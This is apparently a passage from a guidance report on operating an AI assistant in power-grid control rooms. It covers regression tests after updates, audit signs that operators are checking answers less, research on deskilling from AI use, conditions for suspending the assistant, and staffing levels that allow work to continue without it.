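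*Grid-Mind*, an assistant for studying new grid connections (unrelated to Argonne's GridMind), has a fixed set of 56 scenarios for such repeat tests. It passed 49 in the latest reported run (*Grid-Mind*, 2026). A total like this is less useful for approving an update than a list of the scenarios the assistant passed last time and now fails.

Changes to documents and grid data can also undo earlier corrections.

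| Change | How an old error can return | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model again enters 17:00 for 18:00, or ignores an instruction that it used to follow | All test questions and all software limits |
| Edited procedure | A longer paragraph pushes a caution into a different passage from its step | Every question that relies on the document, and a check that the old revision is gone |
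| Changed network model | A breaker has a new number, but the list of synonyms still leads to the old one | Questions about the affected equipment, and several studies compared with the control room's own solver |
| New search settings | The search returns three of four relevant passages | All document questions, especially those with traps |

If an update changes what the assistant can do or how its answers look, the utility should also repeat part of the simulator study, even if the vendor calls the update minor. A vendor that hosts the model may change it without notice. The contract should forbid this, and the utility can run 20 fixed questions every morning to detect unannounced changes. The utility should also keep the previous version ready so that engineers can restore it within minutes.

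### Warning signs in daily use

Before anyone acts on a serious error, audit records can show signs that operators are checking the assistant's answers less. But each sign also has a harmless explanation, so reviewers should investigate it before drawing a conclusion.

| Sign | Example | Harmless explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster approvals | The typical time falls from 14 to 4 seconds | Operators have learned the layout | Compare with the time needed to read the prompt |
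| Fewer opened sources | From 40 to 10 per cent of answers | The answer already displays the relevant step | Ask operators how they checked recent answers |
| Falling correction rate | From 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of answers | The assistant makes fewer errors | Have experts grade a random sample |
| Questions outside the approved task | "Which breaker should I open?" typed into a document search | Curiosity during a quiet shift | Read what the operator did next |

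Approval times are the easiest records to interpret. If a two-line prompt takes about ten seconds to read, an operator who approves it in four seconds has not read all of it.

The correction rate is the most misleading measure. Suppose the assistant gives 3,000 answers a month and 2 per cent of them, or 60, are wrong. In January, operators correct 45 of the 60, or 75 per cent. In June, they correct only 24. If the error rate has fallen to 1 per cent, they are catching 24 of 30 wrong answers (80 per cent), slightly more than in January. If it is still 2 per cent, they are catching 24 of 60 (40 per cent) and missing 36 a month. The number of corrections is the same in both cases, so only independent grading of a sample of answers can distinguish them. The sample has to be large, because four errors in 200 answers are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5 and 5 per cent.

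Managers should not turn these figures into targets for individual operators, because an operator who is rated on opening sources will open them without reading them. GAINE, the evaluation framework by Boring and colleagues, includes periodic audits of users' workflow. An observer who sits with a crew for a shift may notice things that are not in the logs, such as an operator reading the assistant's answers aloud to the colleague who is supposed to check them independently.

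### What is known about skill loss

Operators who let the assistant find every limit and run every study may become slower at doing this themselves. The most discussed evidence that AI has this effect comes from medicine and is contested.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI detection, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4 per cent, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. The study compared two three-month periods, so the season or a different mix of patients could explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the patients did differ and that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

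A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations before using AI and 30.0 per cent afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3 and 27.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not prove that experienced people keep their skills.

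Experiments with puzzles and reading tasks show that using AI can affect people's later work without it, even within a single session. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 168 people answered reading questions. Those who had worked with AI and then lost it solved 76 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 89 per cent for those who had never had it. The group that lost AI also skipped more problems, so part of the difference may come from people losing patience rather than ability. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people's results with AI on logic puzzles overstated how well they did later without it. A utility therefore cannot judge its operators' own skills from shifts on which they used the assistant.

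Aviation has dealt with the problem for longer. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts that investigators of the 2009 Air France crash named a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US aviation regulator now tells airlines that pilots must keep up their manual flying skills.

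Wiggins, Auton and colleagues (2024), in *Sustaining Situational Assessment in Electrical Network Power Control*, tested 21 transmission operators in Australia and New Zealand twice, a year apart, on how quickly and accurately they recognised the signs of a fault. The study did not involve an AI assistant. Years of experience did not predict the second result. Operators who found their job exciting did better, and recent training made a small difference. The study cannot establish cause, since skilled operators may simply enjoy the work more. Still, it is a reason to include senior operators in drills, and to be careful about giving the assistant the interesting diagnoses while operators just watch the screen.

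A reasonable starting point is for each operator to work one ordinary shift a month without the assistant and for each crew to run one emergency drill without it every six months. The utility can compare drill results with those from before launch and increase practice if crews have become slower. It should also require trainees to qualify without the assistant first, because they would otherwise have no unaided skill to maintain. *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a master's thesis based on three interviews, treats skill loss as a risk for the organisation to manage, which is sensible because an operator cannot arrange drills or extra staff alone.

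### Suspending the assistant and working without it

Any operator should be free to stop using the assistant at any time. A shift supervisor should be able to suspend it for the whole control room, but only the manager responsible for the task should be able to restore it. The utility can set the conditions for suspension in advance:

- an operator has acted on a wrong answer that endangered a crew or broke a limit;
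- a severe error has returned after somebody corrected it;
- the audit record has gaps;
- nobody can confirm that the documents or the network model are current;
- the model has changed without approval;
- a crew has failed a drill without the assistant;
- too few people are available to do the work by hand.

Some problems affect only one task. An outdated ratings document is a reason to stop using the assistant for questions about limits, but it may still summarise yesterday's log. A gap in the audit record affects every task, because nobody could investigate the next wrong answer.

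Software can detect some failures before an operator does. *Grid-Mind* has a status signal that shows whether the server, the language model and the solver are working, and a utility can connect such a signal to its own monitoring. When the signal stops, the screen should also clear the last answer, because an operator might mistake it for a current one.

The crew then goes back to the contingency display, the document register and the ordinary search box. These have to stay in working order, with licences, passwords and offline copies of the main procedures. The monthly shifts without the assistant are a good way to test them.

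Staffing is harder to restore than software. Suppose it takes three minutes to answer a question by hand. On an ordinary shift, 50 questions take 150 minutes, or 50 minutes for each of three operators over 12 hours, which is manageable. In the first 15 minutes of a disturbance, however, the crew might need ten answers:

10 × 3 minutes = 30 minutes of work,

enough to keep two operators busy for the whole period. The third would have to handle all the phone calls and switching. If the company had cut the shift to two, nobody would be left for them.

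The utility should therefore set minimum staffing as if the assistant were unavailable, and count any time the assistant saves as extra capacity. During a suspension, it can call in another qualified operator and, until that person arrives, postpone planned outages and other work that can wait. If it cannot staff a suspension of several weeks, it already depends too much on the assistant, and should hire or train more operators before approving the assistant for any further tasks.

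A suspension should end only when the team has found the cause, repeated the relevant tests and told every crew what changed. If the same severe error happens again, or if checking the answers takes longer than the old method, the utility should permanently stop using the assistant for that task. It should still keep the audit records, because a wrong limit from the assistant may be in an outage plan that nobody has carried out yet.
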